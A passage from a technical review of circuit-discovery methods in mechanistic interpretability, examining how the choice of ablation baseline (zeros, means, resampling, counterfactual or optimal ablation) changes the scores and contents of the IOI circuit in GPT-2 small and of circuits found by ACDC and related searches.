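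They suggest that an average over few sentences still contains traces of particular names and pushes the model towards specific wrong answers, and that averaging over more sentences dilutes these traces. This is a conjecture, but it is consistent with the lower scores under resampling, because a resample is an average over one sentence.

The second-order approximation given earlier implies that the score's distance from its limit should shrink in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of sentences in the average. Averaging seven sentences would therefore move the score six-sevenths of the way from its single-resample value to its exact-mean value. The approximation may be poor when nearly every head changes at once, but even then, a score computed with a small reference set depends partly on an arbitrary sample size. An experimenter can avoid this by adding sentences until the score stops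 changing.

### Which sentences the score covers

The 87% combines ABBA sentences, where the indirect object comes first in the opening clause, with BABA sentences, where it comes second. Miller and colleagues scored the orders separately and found that BABA sentences scored consistently higher.

They don't explain why the results differ between ABBA and BABA sentences. One possible cause is that the ablation uses the same ABC averages as replacement values for both orders. If those averages lead later heads to favor whichever name comes second, they will help the circuit on BABA sentences and hurt it on ABBA sentences. Another possibility is that the model uses somewhat different components for the two orders, and the published list covers one set better.

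Some evidence suggests that the form of a sentence affects which components a model uses for the IOI task. Rai and colleagues made seven variants of the task, changing features such as the number of people or the use of the active or passive voice. For each variant, they used an automated method to find a separate circuit containing 5% of the model's connections. They tested whether a circuit from one variant worked on another, and counted a failure only when the loss was larger than the random variation in the test sets. They compared seven pairs of variants in GPT-2 small. The circuits transferred in only one direction for six pairs and in neither direction for the other.

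Wu, Tonin and Cevher (*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, 2026) reach a similar conclusion about templates. They identified a circuit for each of 1,000 sentences and compared which connections the circuits shared. In GPT-2 small and another small model, sentences from different templates tended to have different circuits on all three tasks they studied, including IOI.

If the same is true of the original 15 templates, the 87% averages over sentences that the model handles in partly different ways. A high average doesn't rule this out. When Rai and colleagues mixed two unrelated tasks, one automatically selected circuit scored 0.92 on arithmetic and 0.70 on a task about which object is in which box. The circuit they found for arithmetic alone scored −0.17 on the box task. The mixed circuit mostly combined connections from the separate circuits, so its good scores were not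 evidence of a single mechanism.

### The order of averaging

Wang and colleagues got the 87% by averaging the logit differences over all sentences, for both the circuit and the full model, and then comparing the two averages. Miller and colleagues found that calculating a percentage for each sentence and then averaging the percentages gives substantially higher scores.

Take two sentences. On one, the full model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3. On the other, the full model's is 0.5 and the circuit's is 1. The ratio of the averages is

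$$\frac{(3+1)/2}{(4+0.5)/2} = \frac{2}{2.25} \approx 89\%$$

The separate percentages are 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. The circuit can therefore look slightly too weak or much too strong, depending on how the same four numbers are combined.

The ratio of averages gives more weight to sentences on which the model strongly prefers the correct name. The average of percentages gives every sentence the same weight. If m is the full model's logit difference on a sentence and r is the fraction the circuit recovers, the two scores differ by

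$$\mathbb{E}[r] - \frac{\mathbb{E}[rm]}{\mathbb{E}[m]} = -\frac{\text{Cov}(r,m)}{\mathbb{E}[m]}$$

The average of percentages is therefore higher exactly when r and m are negatively correlated, that is, when the circuit tends to recover a larger fraction on sentences where the model has a weaker preference. Miller and colleagues obtained higher scores, which implies that this holds for the IOI circuit.

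When a reviewer of the IOI paper asked about this, the reply was that the order makes no difference because averaging is linear. That is true of a difference between two logits, but a percentage also involves division, which is not linear.

Researchers still use both orders of averaging and dividing. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) divides one average by another, after subtracting the fully ablated model's score from both. *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) averages the fractions for single pairs of prompts, so that a few pairs with large differences do not dominate. *The Validation Gap* (2025) also averages percentages, and its search adds connections until the circuit scores between 99% and 101%, although an average in that range can include some sentences at 50% and others at 150%.

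Other measures prevent this cancellation. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) suggests taking the absolute difference between the circuit and the model on each example before averaging. *Query Circuits* (2025) turns the difference into a score between 0 and 1 that penalizes overshooting and undershooting equally. The table applies the four measures to the two invented sentences. The last row is calculated on the assumption that the model has no preference on the corrupted version of either sentence.

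| Measure | Sentence with 4 and 3 | Sentence with 0.5 and 1 | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio of averages | – | – | 89% |
| Average of percentages | 75% | 200% | 137.5% |
| Average absolute difference | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 logits |
| Bounded score (1 is best) | 0.75 | 0 | 0.375 |

The circuit does better on the sentence with 0.5 and 1 when measured by absolute difference from the model, but worse by either of the measures that divide separately for each sentence.

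### How the circuit does on single sentences

Scores vary widely between individual IOI sentences. Miller and colleagues found interquartile ranges (the spread of the middle half of the scores) of up to 50 percentage points, and outliers in the tens of thousands of percent. They concluded that the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences, and that a good circuit should have low variance as well as a good average. Otherwise, its discoverers may have selected it partly because scores that were far too high offset scores that were far too low.

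A circuit that does nothing unusual can score 10,000% on a sentence where the full model's logit difference is close to zero. If the full model's difference is 0.02 and the circuit's is 2, the circuit scores 10,000%. If the full model's difference is −0.02, the same circuit scores −10,000%, although it gives the correct name the higher logit and the full model does not. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name the higher logit on 0.7% of IOI sentences, so its logit difference is probably close to zero on some sentences. One score of 10,000% among 1,000 sentences raises the average of the percentages by about 10 points and hardly affects the median.

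Wu and colleagues make this argument more generally. They studied automatically selected circuits and found that scores far from 100% tend to occur where the full model's behavior is weak. They consider the variation between sentences largely benign and attribute the extreme scores to the definition of the measure and to a mechanism in the model that they call selective contribution scaling.

Their argument accounts well for the outliers, but a few sentences with tiny denominators cannot produce an interquartile range of 50 points. Ordinary variation in the denominator, the intact model's logit difference, could produce much of it. This difference has a standard deviation of around 30% of its mean. If it were normally distributed and the circuit's difference were 3.10 on every sentence, the middle half of the model's differences would run from about 2.84 to 4.28, and the middle half of the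 circuit's scores from 72% to 109%, a range of 37 points.

A circuit like that would still work, since it would always prefer the correct name by a wide margin, but it would miss everything that makes the model more confident about one sentence than another. Whether the variation is benign depends on whether the circuit is supposed to explain why GPT-2 small usually picks Mary or how strongly the model prefers her in a given sentence.

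The IOI circuit also differs greatly from the full model on some sentences when the measure has no denominator. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) searched for the inputs on which the two differ most, using resample ablation and the KL divergence, which compares the probabilities they assign to all possible next words. The circuit failed to behave like the model even on ordinary sentences from the IOI task. Small denominators cannot explain that result, but the inclusion of all possible next words might. The circuit's discoverers claimed only that it chooses between the two names, and the KL divergence also counts changes in the probability of every other word.

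## Do automated searches find a different circuit under a different baseline?

Wang and colleagues found most of the IOI circuit by hand, using activations from ABC sentences as replacements. Repeating their search with other replacements would take a lot of work, but an automated search can run twice with only the replacements changed. Conmy and colleagues did this with three search algorithms, using activations from ABC sentences in one set of runs and zeros in the other.

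### How ACDC works

"Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability" introduces ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). The algorithm treats the model as a graph whose nodes are attention heads and MLPs, and determines which edges the circuit needs. GPT-2 small has 32,923 edges when the graph separates each head's queries, keys and values.

On the IOI task, the search runs as follows.

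1. Pair each IOI sentence with an ABC sentence. Run the model on the ABC sentences and store all its activations.
2. Start with the whole graph as the candidate circuit H.
3. Go to the output node and take its incoming edges one at a time, beginning with those from the latest layers.
4. Replace what the edge carries with its stored value from the ABC sentence, and measure how far the model's predictions now are from those of the intact model G.
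5. If the distance has grown by less than a threshold τ, drop the edge for good. Otherwise restore it.
6. Move back to the next node and repeat until the search reaches the input.

The distance is the KL divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next word, averaged over the sentences. ACDC therefore drops an edge e when

$$D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H \setminus e) - D_{KL}(G\,\|\,H) < \tau$$

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the divergence is 0.20. If cutting an edge raises the divergence to 0.23, ACDC removes the edge. If cutting the next edge raises it from 0.23 to 0.31, ACDC keeps that edge. The threshold applies to each cut separately, so many small increases can add up to a final divergence far above τ. ACDC also removes any edge whose removal lowers the divergence, even if the edge contributes to the model's computation and removing it happens to offset an earlier error.

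The replacement value determines how much removing an edge affects the model's output, and it stays in place on every edge the search has already removed. By the time ACDC tests the early layers of GPT-2 small, many edges into the later layers already carry ABC activations or zeros.

The order of the tests can matter too. If two heads do the same job and either is enough, cutting the first does no harm, so ACDC drops it. Cutting the second would then do a lot of harm, so ACDC keeps it. If ACDC tested them in the opposite order, it would keep the first and drop the second. The IOI circuit has eleven heads that can move the correct name to the output, so a search like this could easily keep a few of them and drop the rest.

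In one IOI run, with 50 sentences from a single template and a threshold of 0.0575, ACDC kept nine heads. All nine are on the list of 26, and they are enough to complete the task. The paper contradicts itself about their classes. One passage says they include Previous Token Heads, S-Inhibition Heads and Name Mover Heads, and another says the Previous Token Heads are missing.

### Two other searches

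Subnetwork probing uses gradient descent to learn a mask over the model's components that balances accurate predictions against keeping few components. Head importance scoring ranks components by a gradient-based estimate of how much replacing each one would change the result. Both methods originally replaced activations with zeros, and Conmy and colleagues adapted them to allow activations from corrupted sentences as well.

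The formula for head importance shows exactly where the replacement value enters. For a component c with activation a_c, the score is

$$I_c = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(a_c(x_i) - a_c(x_i')\big)^{\top}\,\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial a_c}\right|$$

where F is the measure of performance, x_i an IOI sentence and x_i′ the matching ABC sentence. With zeros, the term a_c(x_i′) disappears. If the activation consists of a constant m and a varying part v, the bracket contains v(x_i) − v(x_i′) for ABC activations and m + v(x_i) for zeros. A head that writes the same large vector on every sentence therefore scores nothing in the first case, and may rank near the top in the second.

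ACDC should treat constants in a similar way. When all of a component's inputs carry ABC activations, it outputs its ABC value whether or not the search cuts its outgoing edges, so Conmy and colleagues could remove such components without changing the result. A component whose inputs are all zero can still output a constant from its biases, and later layers may depend on that constant. A search that uses zero ablation may therefore keep the component even though it carries no information about the sentence.

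### Scoring a search against the manual circuit

Conmy and colleagues needed a list of the correct edges to score the searches, but Wang and colleagues had published the circuit as a diagram of connections between classes of heads. For each arrow in the diagram, Conmy and colleagues connected every head in the first class to every head in the second. They also included all the connections between these heads, the MLPs, the input and the output. The resulting circuit has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the edges in the graph.

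They then ran each search at many settings, from very strict to very lenient. For each resulting circuit, they calculated the share of the 1,041 edges it contained (the true-positive rate) and the share of all other edges it contained (the false-positive rate). Plotting one rate against the other gives a curve, and the area under it is the AUC. A search that ranked all 1,041 edges above all the others would have an AUC of 1.

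A search can have a high AUC and still return a poor circuit, because the graph contains about 31,900 edges outside the manual circuit. A false-positive rate of 10% means roughly 3,200 wrong edges, three times the number of edges in the manual circuit.

A search can have an AUC near 0.5 and still do better than guessing, because Conmy and colleagues drew the curve between measured points as steps that give the smallest possible area. Suppose a search produces only one circuit between the empty graph and the full one, with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 10%. The stepped curve has an area of 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, whereas joining the points with straight lines would give 0.75.

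### The IOI results

The table gives the AUCs for searches that used the KL divergence. The rows for nodes measure only whether a search picked the right components, not whether it picked the right connections between them.

| Search | Scored on | ABC activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Edges | 0.869 | 0.539 |
| ACDC | Nodes | 0.880 | 0.458 |
| Subnetwork probing | Edges | 0.823 | 0.486 |
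| Subnetwork probing | Nodes | 0.842 | 0.605 |
| Head importance | Edges | 0.789 | 0.792 |
| Head importance | Nodes | 0.668 | 0.671 |

ACDC and subnetwork probing agree much less with the manual circuit when ablated activations are replaced with zeros. Since each search scored differently under the two replacements, it must have produced different circuits. The AUC doesn't measure how much those circuits have in common, because it compares each one only with the manual circuit.

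There is reason to doubt that head importance is as unaffected by the baseline as it appears. Conmy and colleagues report 16 AUCs for head importance under each replacement, covering five tasks, and 14 of them are identical to three decimal places under both, which is unexpected from two different formulas. The same runs may appear in both tables. If so, the unchanged 0.79 is not evidence of how the method responds to zeros.

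The other two searches also agreed less with manual circuits on two further language tasks: the Python documentation task described earlier and Greater-Than, in which GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year. ACDC's edge score fell from 0.982 to 0.906 on the documentation task and from 0.853 to 0.701 on Greater-Than. Subnetwork probing's score fell further, from 0.937 to 0.428 on the documentation task and from 0.806 to 0.163 on Greater-Than.

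In the documentation task, the choice of baseline also changed the circuit itself. At one threshold, with the logit difference as its objective, ACDC kept 98 edges using corrupted activations and 177 using zeros. The larger circuit performed worse, with a logit difference of −2.9, compared with 0.32 for the smaller circuit and 0.48 for the intact model.

Zeros did better on a task where a two-layer model continues a repeated sequence, such as completing "Vernon Dursley and Petunia Durs" with "ley". Conmy and colleagues had no list of correct edges for this task, so they compared circuits by size and KL divergence from the model. All three searches generally got lower divergences with zeros. The researchers found this puzzling because zeros are probably more destructive, and suggested that zeros may particularly damage components that work against the correct answer.

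A lower divergence doesn't prove that the circuit is real, however. As a control, the researchers ran the same searches on a reset network, which had lost what it had learned. Head importance and subnetwork probing could still improve their scores on this network with zeros as the baseline, and subnetwork probing could do so to some extent with corrupted activations. The researchers took this as a sign that these two methods are more likely than ACDC to find circuits that don't exist.

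Changing ACDC's objective affected its edge score on IOI almost as much as changing the replacement activations. With ABC activations, the score dropped from 0.869 to 0.589 when the objective was to raise the logit difference instead of to match the model's predictions. Replacing the ABC activations with zeros under the logit-difference objective lowered the score further, to 0.447.

### Why the searches miss the negative heads

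ACDC found no Negative Name Mover Heads at any threshold when its objective was the logit difference. These heads lower the logit difference, so cutting their connections raises it, and ACDC discards them. Without them, a circuit can have a much larger logit difference than the full model. Conmy and colleagues obtained small circuits with logit differences of over 15 on the IOI task.

Using the KL divergence helped with this problem only at very small thresholds, even though it counts any departure from the model's predictions as an error, including too much confidence in the right name. At a threshold of 0.00398, about a fourteenth of the threshold that gave nine heads, ACDC kept 443 edges, including some from heads 10.7 and 11.10. It also kept several heads that Wang and colleagues don't list, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

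It is hard to say whether those additional heads are mistakes. The manual search was incomplete by its own tests, so heads 9.2 and 11.11 could be part of the mechanism. Either way, they count as errors in the AUC.

### A model whose correct circuit is known

Miller and colleagues examined this kind of scoring in two tiny transformers built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into a model's weights. Researchers can read the program to see what each connection does, so they don't have to reverse-engineer the model. Conmy and colleagues had already tested their searches on the same two models.

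One of them, X-Proportion, reads a sequence of letters and outputs, at each position, the proportion of letters so far that are "x". For the sequence y, x, z, x, w, the correct outputs are 0, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4 and 2/5. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but the program doesn't use the first head or the second MLP. The remaining nodes are the input, the first MLP, the second layer's head and the output.

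The disputed edge runs directly from the input to this head. It carries the letter at each position and the position's number, but the head uses only the number. Information about which letters are "x" has to reach the head through the MLP.

Take the fourth position in the example, where the edge carries "x, position 4". What happens when a search cuts the edge depends on the replacement:

- **Resampling** from the sequence z, w, w, y, x puts "y, position 4" on the edge. The letter is wrong, but the head ignores it. The position is still right, so the output stays the same and the search drops the edge.
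- **Zeros** remove the position as well. The head can no longer tell which letters to count, the output changes, and the search keeps the edge.

Averaging over many sequences would also preserve the position information, since the fourth letter has the same position in every sequence. Mean ablation would therefore lead to the same circuit as resampling here.

Conmy and colleagues had included the edge in their reference circuit, which is correct for zero ablation. When Miller and colleagues tested searches that used resampling, the searches could not fully recover this circuit. After Miller and colleagues removed the edges that resampling makes unnecessary, ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance all recovered the circuit perfectly. The same happened with the other compiled model, which reverses a list.

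The modified versions of subnetwork probing and head importance scored edges directly. The earlier versions selected nodes and kept every edge between them, so they could not leave out a useless connection between two important components.

Together, the two papers cover three of the four possible combinations for ACDC on X-Proportion:

| Search uses | Reference circuit for zeros | Reference circuit for resampling |
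|---|---|---|
| Zeros | Perfect recovery | Not reported |
| Resampling | AUC of 0.679 | Perfect recovery |

In the remaining combination, a search with zero ablation should find one edge too many. Researchers can't use any of these scores to judge whether ACDC is a good algorithm unless they also know which ablation the reference circuit is based on.

However, Conmy and colleagues write that they randomised the position information in their corrupted sequences, because otherwise they would not have recovered components that depend only on position. If they did this in the runs behind the 0.679, resampling would have destroyed the position information too, and the edge would have belonged in the circuit. The argument by Miller and colleagues would then not explain that low score, though their own perfect recovery would be unaffected.

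The discrepancy strengthens their general point. Even with resampling, whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether position varies among the sequences the replacements come from, just as it matters for IOI whether the reference sentences repeat a name.

### What this means for the manual IOI circuit

A search that uses ABC activations targets roughly what Wang and colleagues looked for. A search that uses zeros is broader because zeros also delete the information that a name should come next, so it would tend to keep any edge that helps the model produce a name at all. The manual circuit excludes these edges by design, so each would count as a false positive.

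The fall from 0.869 to 0.539 is therefore poor evidence that zero ablation makes ACDC less accurate. Miller and colleagues warn that overlap with a "ground truth" can be misleading if researchers found that ground truth with a different ablation.

For X-Proportion, reading the program was a way to correct the reference. GPT-2 small has no such program, and nobody can say in advance which edges a correct zero-ablation circuit for IOI would contain. One could still test the explanation on the edges that ACDC keeps only under zero ablation. If the explanation is right, many of these edges should also matter on ABC sentences, where the model has to produce a name but has no repeated name to avoid.

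The match between ACDC and the manual search isn't complete even with ABC activations. Three differences stand out:

- **Untested edges.** Wang and colleagues measured, for example, how each S-Inhibition Head affects the queries of the Name Mover Heads taken together. The list of 1,041 edges assumes that each of the four S-Inhibition Heads matters to each of the three Name Mover Heads. If one of those twelve connections is useless, a search loses marks for dropping it.
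- **Backup heads.** The eight backups entered the manual circuit only after a knockout of the Name Mover Heads. ACDC never performs that knockout deliberately. It tests the output's incoming edges from the latest layers first, so it tests most of the backups while the Name Mover Heads are still intact.
- **Token positions.** The manual circuit assigns each head to one position, whereas ACDC made a single decision per edge for the whole sentence.

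Ignoring positions can hide part of a mechanism. In the documentation task, one head does two different jobs at two positions, and Conmy and colleagues note that ACDC's output could not reveal this. They ignored positions there because separating them in long prompts would have made the search much slower. ACDC can separate the effects of individual positions, and they used it to do so in an experiment on how GPT-2 small predicts gendered pronouns, where it pointed to some surprising ones.

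Conmy and colleagues acknowledge that the reference circuits they treat as the correct answer probably contain superfluous edges and lack some important ones. Their test of the 1,041-edge circuit supports this. When they replaced everything else, the circuit had a logit difference of 3.24 on their sentences, 79% of the full model's 4.11, and a KL divergence of 0.44.

### How much do searches differ under one baseline?

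When two searches with different baselines return different circuits, the baseline may not be the reason, because ACDC can also return different circuits when only the sample of prompts changes. Judging the baseline's effect requires knowing how large this variation is.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured this on a copying task in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. The model sees five random words, a target word and ten distracting words, then the first five words again, and has to output the target. The corrupted prompts replace the repeated five words with random ones. The researchers ran ACDC with resampling separately on common and rare words, and repeated each run three times with fresh prompts.

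In the smallest model, 68–73% of the edges appeared in all three runs, compared with only 21–27% in the largest. The circuits still worked almost equally well on the test prompts from other runs, where they kept between 99.0% and 101.7% of their accuracy, depending on the model.

Circuits for common and rare words also shared slightly fewer edges with each other than circuits from repeated runs on the same kind of word did. In the largest model, the overlap (shared edges divided by all edges in either circuit) was 0.385 between repeated runs and 0.366 between different kinds of word. If Bayat Makou and colleagues had run ACDC only once on each kind of word, they would have seen two very different circuits and could have concluded that the model has a separate mechanism for each.

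Comparing an ACDC run on IOI that uses ABC activations with one that uses zeros also requires a second ABC run on different sentences, to measure how much the circuit changes from sampling alone. The drops that Conmy and colleagues report are probably too large and too consistent to come from sampling alone, since the scores of both ACDC and subnetwork probing fell on all three language tasks. It is still unknown how much of the change in individual edges is due to zeros.

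The components a search finds also depend largely on its algorithm. Li and Subramani compared two gradient-based searches on six tasks, including IOI, in five models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Both searches used the same corrupted prompts. At the level of heads and MLPs, the two algorithms' circuits for the same task had an average overlap of only 0.23, while circuits that one of the algorithms found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

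These automated circuits also differ greatly from the one Wang and colleagues described, which has no MLPs because they searched only among attention heads. In Llama-3.2-3B, MLPs make up about 4% of the model's components but up to 41% of a circuit's. In the two Gemma models, one of the algorithms returned circuits made almost entirely of MLPs.

### Testing the circuits in another way

Bayat Makou and colleagues compared two ways of testing a circuit found by ACDC, using the same resampled activations for both. In an edge-level test, only the edges that ACDC selected carry real information. In a source-level test, any component with at least one selected edge keeps all its outgoing connections, including those that ACDC rejected. The node ablation that Wang and colleagues used is similarly permissive.

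The researchers applied both tests to the edges shared by the circuits for all kinds of word. The accuracy of these shared edges ranged from 0.12 to 0.62 in the edge-level test and from 0.51 to 0.99 in the source-level test. In the largest model, the two accuracies differed by 0.85. A researcher who used only the more permissive source-level test would have thought that a small set of edges was enough for nearly the whole task, when most of the performance depended on edges outside that set.

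The IOI circuit's score had instead risen when the test switched from nodes to edges. The two results are compatible because the rejected connections in the copying task mostly helped the model find the right word, whereas those left out of the IOI circuit seem on balance to hinder it. A permissive test can therefore raise or lower a circuit's score, because it includes the effects of connections that the circuit excludes.

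Bayat Makou and colleagues also changed the replacement value. They had found that edges selected for only one kind of word helped slightly more on that kind than on others. With resampling, this advantage was 0.016 to 0.028 in accuracy and statistically significant in all five models. With zeros, it shrank to 0.012 or less. With averages, it wasn't significant in any model. They concluded that the advantage was a product of resampling, not a sign of specialised mechanisms.

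Their conclusion is more convincing for some of the numbers than for others:

| Model | Advantage with resampling | Advantage with averages |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.023 | 0.016 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.022 | 0.015 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.016 | 0.068 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.028 | 0.069 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.023 | 0.048 |

In the three largest models, the advantage with averages was at least twice as large as with resampling, but it was not statistically significant because the results varied more. Under averages, the shared core also stopped working almost entirely in these models, so the comparison started from close to zero. Zeros caused a similar problem by reducing the same three models to near chance. With hardly any correct answers, there was little room for one set of edges to do better than another.

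The broader claim, that edges selected for one kind of word help with all kinds, still held when averages replaced resampling. Those edges gave the other kinds 66% to 96% of the benefit, compared with 81% to 97% under resampling.

Li and Subramani found closer agreement between baselines when they repeated their tests with averages over corrupted prompts instead of zeros. They removed the components that appeared in at least half of the circuits for individual prompts, and measured how much accuracy the model lost on the same task and on other tasks. Across 180 combinations of model and tasks, the losses under the two baselines correlated at 0.97 for both search algorithms. The circuits were hardly specific to their tasks under either baseline. For one algorithm, removing a task's own components lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's components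 when the replacement was zero, and by 1.6 points more when it was an average.

The agreement may be closer partly because Li and Subramani removed only the circuit, while Bayat Makou and colleagues removed everything outside it, as the IOI faithfulness test does, and so replaced far more activations.

Both studies tested fixed circuits with different replacements. All the circuits came from searches with corrupted prompts, so the agreement between zeros and averages in the tests doesn't mean that a search with either would have selected the same components. On IOI, the comparison by Conmy and colleagues suggests that a search with zeros would select different ones.

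## Is there a correct baseline?

Miller and colleagues (2024) argue that the ablation helps define the task, so researchers must decide what the circuit should do before choosing a baseline. Li and Janson (2024) argue instead that researchers should use the replacement that harms the model's performance least, and show how to find it.

### The ablation as part of the task

Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts doesn't determine an optimal circuit unless the researcher also specifies the ablation and the metric. In their example from the IOI task, replacing the other heads' outputs with zeros means the circuit has to make the model output a name at all, as well as the right one, whereas with ABC averages it only has to produce the right name.

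On this view, the two circuits would be answers to different questions and neither would be a mistake, as with the disputed edge in X-Proportion. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) agree in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, that the altered sentence largely defines the task. They write that if it replaces a name with a random one, the task is to choose the indirect object over a random name, not simply to produce the indirect object.

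However, zero ablation is a poor way to find the wider circuit, because the resulting circuit would also have to include heads that only supply constants for every kind of text. Replacing activations with their average over ordinary web text would work better.

The metric would also have to change, because the logit difference ignores any boost that both names share. The probability of the correct name would show whether the circuit makes the model output a name.

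Miller and colleagues do think some choices have right answers. If a researcher describes a circuit as a set of edges, the test should ablate edges, and if the description specifies token positions, the test should respect them. Wang and colleagues specified both. By this rule, the right test of their circuit is edge ablation at the specified positions, which gave a median score well over 100%.

### Differences that the task doesn't explain

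This account explains why zeros and ABC averages lead to different circuits. It explains less well why averages give different results from resampling, which uses single sentences from the same ABC set. Miller and colleagues say that both methods delete the information that varies across the set and keep what is constant, so both should define the same task. Yet under node ablation, the circuit scored significantly lower with resampling than with averages.

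The circuit's score also rose with the number of sentences in the average. But it would be odd to say that the task of choosing between Mary and John changes when the average includes a hundred reference sentences instead of seven.

Choosing the task therefore narrows the set of reference sentences, but it doesn't determine what to compute from them. The remaining differences must come from how the inserted value affects the rest of the model, the problem Li and Janson address.

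### The best performance without a component

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could perform the task, at best, without a given component. Their loss is the KL divergence between the predictions of the ablated model and those of the intact one, averaged over prompts. The increase in this loss from ablation is the ablation loss gap, Δ. The intact model has a loss of zero by definition, so no circuit can outperform it or score above 100%.

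Li and Janson take removing a component to mean replacing its activation with a value that is statistically independent of the prompt. They call this total ablation. The value can be zero, the mean activation over a fixed set of prompts, or the activation from a randomly drawn prompt.

Counterfactual ablation depends on the prompt, because it takes the activation from a version of the same prompt that changes only the task-relevant words and keeps the template, place and object. Strictly speaking, the ABC averages in the original study also depend on the prompt, because Wang and colleagues used a different average for each template.

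Every total ablation deletes all the information the component carried about the prompt. It can also cause spoofing, in which the inserted value misleads the model. Li and Janson illustrate the difference with a classifier that has two possible inputs and depends on one component to tell them apart. If the component's information is missing, the model should give each label a probability of one half, for a loss of log 2 (about 0.69). If the ablation instead inserts the component's output for the other input, the model puts all its probability on the wrong label, and the loss is infinite.

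The S-Inhibition Heads are a less extreme example. Without information about which name to avoid, the model should favor neither name on average, but replacing these heads' outputs with those from a sentence with the roles swapped made it favor the wrong name.

### Optimal ablation

To keep spoofing as small as possible, Li and Janson replace the component's output with the constant that hurts the model least. Let M(x) be the intact model's prediction on the prompt x, and M(x, a) its prediction when a replaces the component's output. The optimal constant is

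$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\big[\mathcal{L}(M(x,a),\, M(x))\big]$$

where D is the distribution of task prompts and 𝓛 is the KL divergence. There is no formula for a*, so they usually start from the component's average over the task prompts and improve it by gradient descent.

No total ablation can produce a smaller loss gap. To prove this, we write g(a) for the expected loss in the brackets above, so the optimal gap is g(a*).

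1. A total ablation inserts some value r that doesn't depend on the prompt. With zeros or a mean, r is always the same. With resampling, it is random.
2. Because r is independent of x, we can average over the prompts first, with r held fixed. The ablation's expected loss is then the average of g(r) over the possible values of r.
3. By the definition of a*, g(r) is at least g(a*) for every r, so its average is too.

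In symbols,

$$\Delta_{opt} = g(a^*) \le \mathbb{E}_r[g(r)] = \Delta$$

Step 2 fails for counterfactual ablation, because its replacement depends on the prompt. Counterfactual ablation can therefore have a smaller gap than optimal ablation.

Li and Janson also show that the optimal constant is the mean, as in mean ablation, if the model's output is a linear function of the component's output, the loss is the squared error, and an independence assumption holds. The optimal constant can differ from the mean when the later steps are non-linear.

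Take the invented neuron from earlier, which outputs max(0, v) when a head sends it a signal v of +1 or −1. The intact neuron outputs 1 half the time and 0 the other half. With the squared error in its output as the loss, the results are:

| Replacement | Value of v | Neuron's output | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Resample | +1 or −1 at random | 1 or 0 | 0.5 |
| Optimal | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

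All three replacements delete information about the original sign of v. Li and Janson would therefore attribute at most 0.25 of the loss to deletion and the excess under the other two replacements to spoofing.

Even the best constant can give later layers false information. Li and Janson acknowledge that if a component normally carries strong, exact information, there may be no value that conveys uncertainty about the prompt. Training the model with dropout on its components could make zero a neutral value, because later layers would learn to treat it as the absence of information. But this changes the model, and Li and Janson expect it to spread the same computation across many components, making the model harder to analyse.

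### Six baselines on the IOI task

Li and Janson compared six replacements on IOI prompts by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLPs separately. The third column below gives the optimal gap as a percentage of the gap under each baseline, for the median component. The fourth shows how closely each baseline's ranking of the components matches the ranking under counterfactual ablation.

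| Baseline | Source of the replacement | Optimal gap ÷ this gap | Rank correlation | Mean gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | 11.1% | 0.590 | 0.0584 |
| Mean | All IOI sentences | 33.0% | 0.825 | 0.0405 |
| Resample | A random IOI sentence | 17.7% | 0.828 | 0.0559 |
| Counterfactual mean | All altered sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 | 0.0412 |
| Counterfactual | The same prompt with new names | 88.9% | 1 | 0.0296 |
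| Optimal | Fitted to IOI sentences | 100% | 0.907 | 0.0035 |

Wang and colleagues rejected the plain mean, which averages over IOI sentences, so the counterfactual mean is closer to their ABC average. For the median component, the gap under counterfactual mean ablation is about three times the gap under optimal ablation. Li and Janson attribute all of the excess to spoofing.

The counterfactual mean still differs from the original baseline because Li and Janson averaged each token position across all templates, not within each one. Some of the excess may come from this pooling, and averaging within each template might do less damage.

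The altered sentences may also not match the ABC distribution. Li and Janson say their altered prompts contain "random distinct names", but one of their examples repeats a name, with Charlie and David finding a bone and Charlie giving it away. If most of the altered sentences repeat a name, that would explain why the two kinds of mean gave nearly identical results.

The resampling result needs a similar caveat. The replacement sentence could come from any template, so words at the same position often had different roles. Li and Janson cite this mismatch to explain why resampling did so much damage on IOI. The 17.7% is therefore weak evidence about resampling from an ABC sentence with the same template, which is closer to their counterfactual ablation.

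The last column gives a very different comparison with counterfactual ablation. For the median component, the optimal gap is 88.9% of the counterfactual gap, but the mean counterfactual gap is more than eight times the mean optimal gap. A minority of components must therefore have counterfactual gaps far above their optimal ones. These include components that counterfactual ablation identifies as important, so the choice between the two methods matters most for the components an IOI researcher would study.

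Li and Janson consider counterfactual ablation the best of the earlier methods where suitable prompts exist, because the counterfactual prompt shares most of its words with the original, which limits conflicting information. They take its correlation of 0.907 with their own method as support for theirs. The correlation shows that the two methods mostly agree on the order of the components, but not on how much each one matters.

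### Circuits under optimal ablation

Li and Janson then searched for whole circuits among the model's 32,491 edges. Their search method, uniform gradient sampling, estimates the probability that each edge belongs in the circuit. During training, some edges carry a random mixture of their real and replacement values, and the method updates its estimates based on how this mixing affects the loss. It can adjust the replacement constants at the same time.

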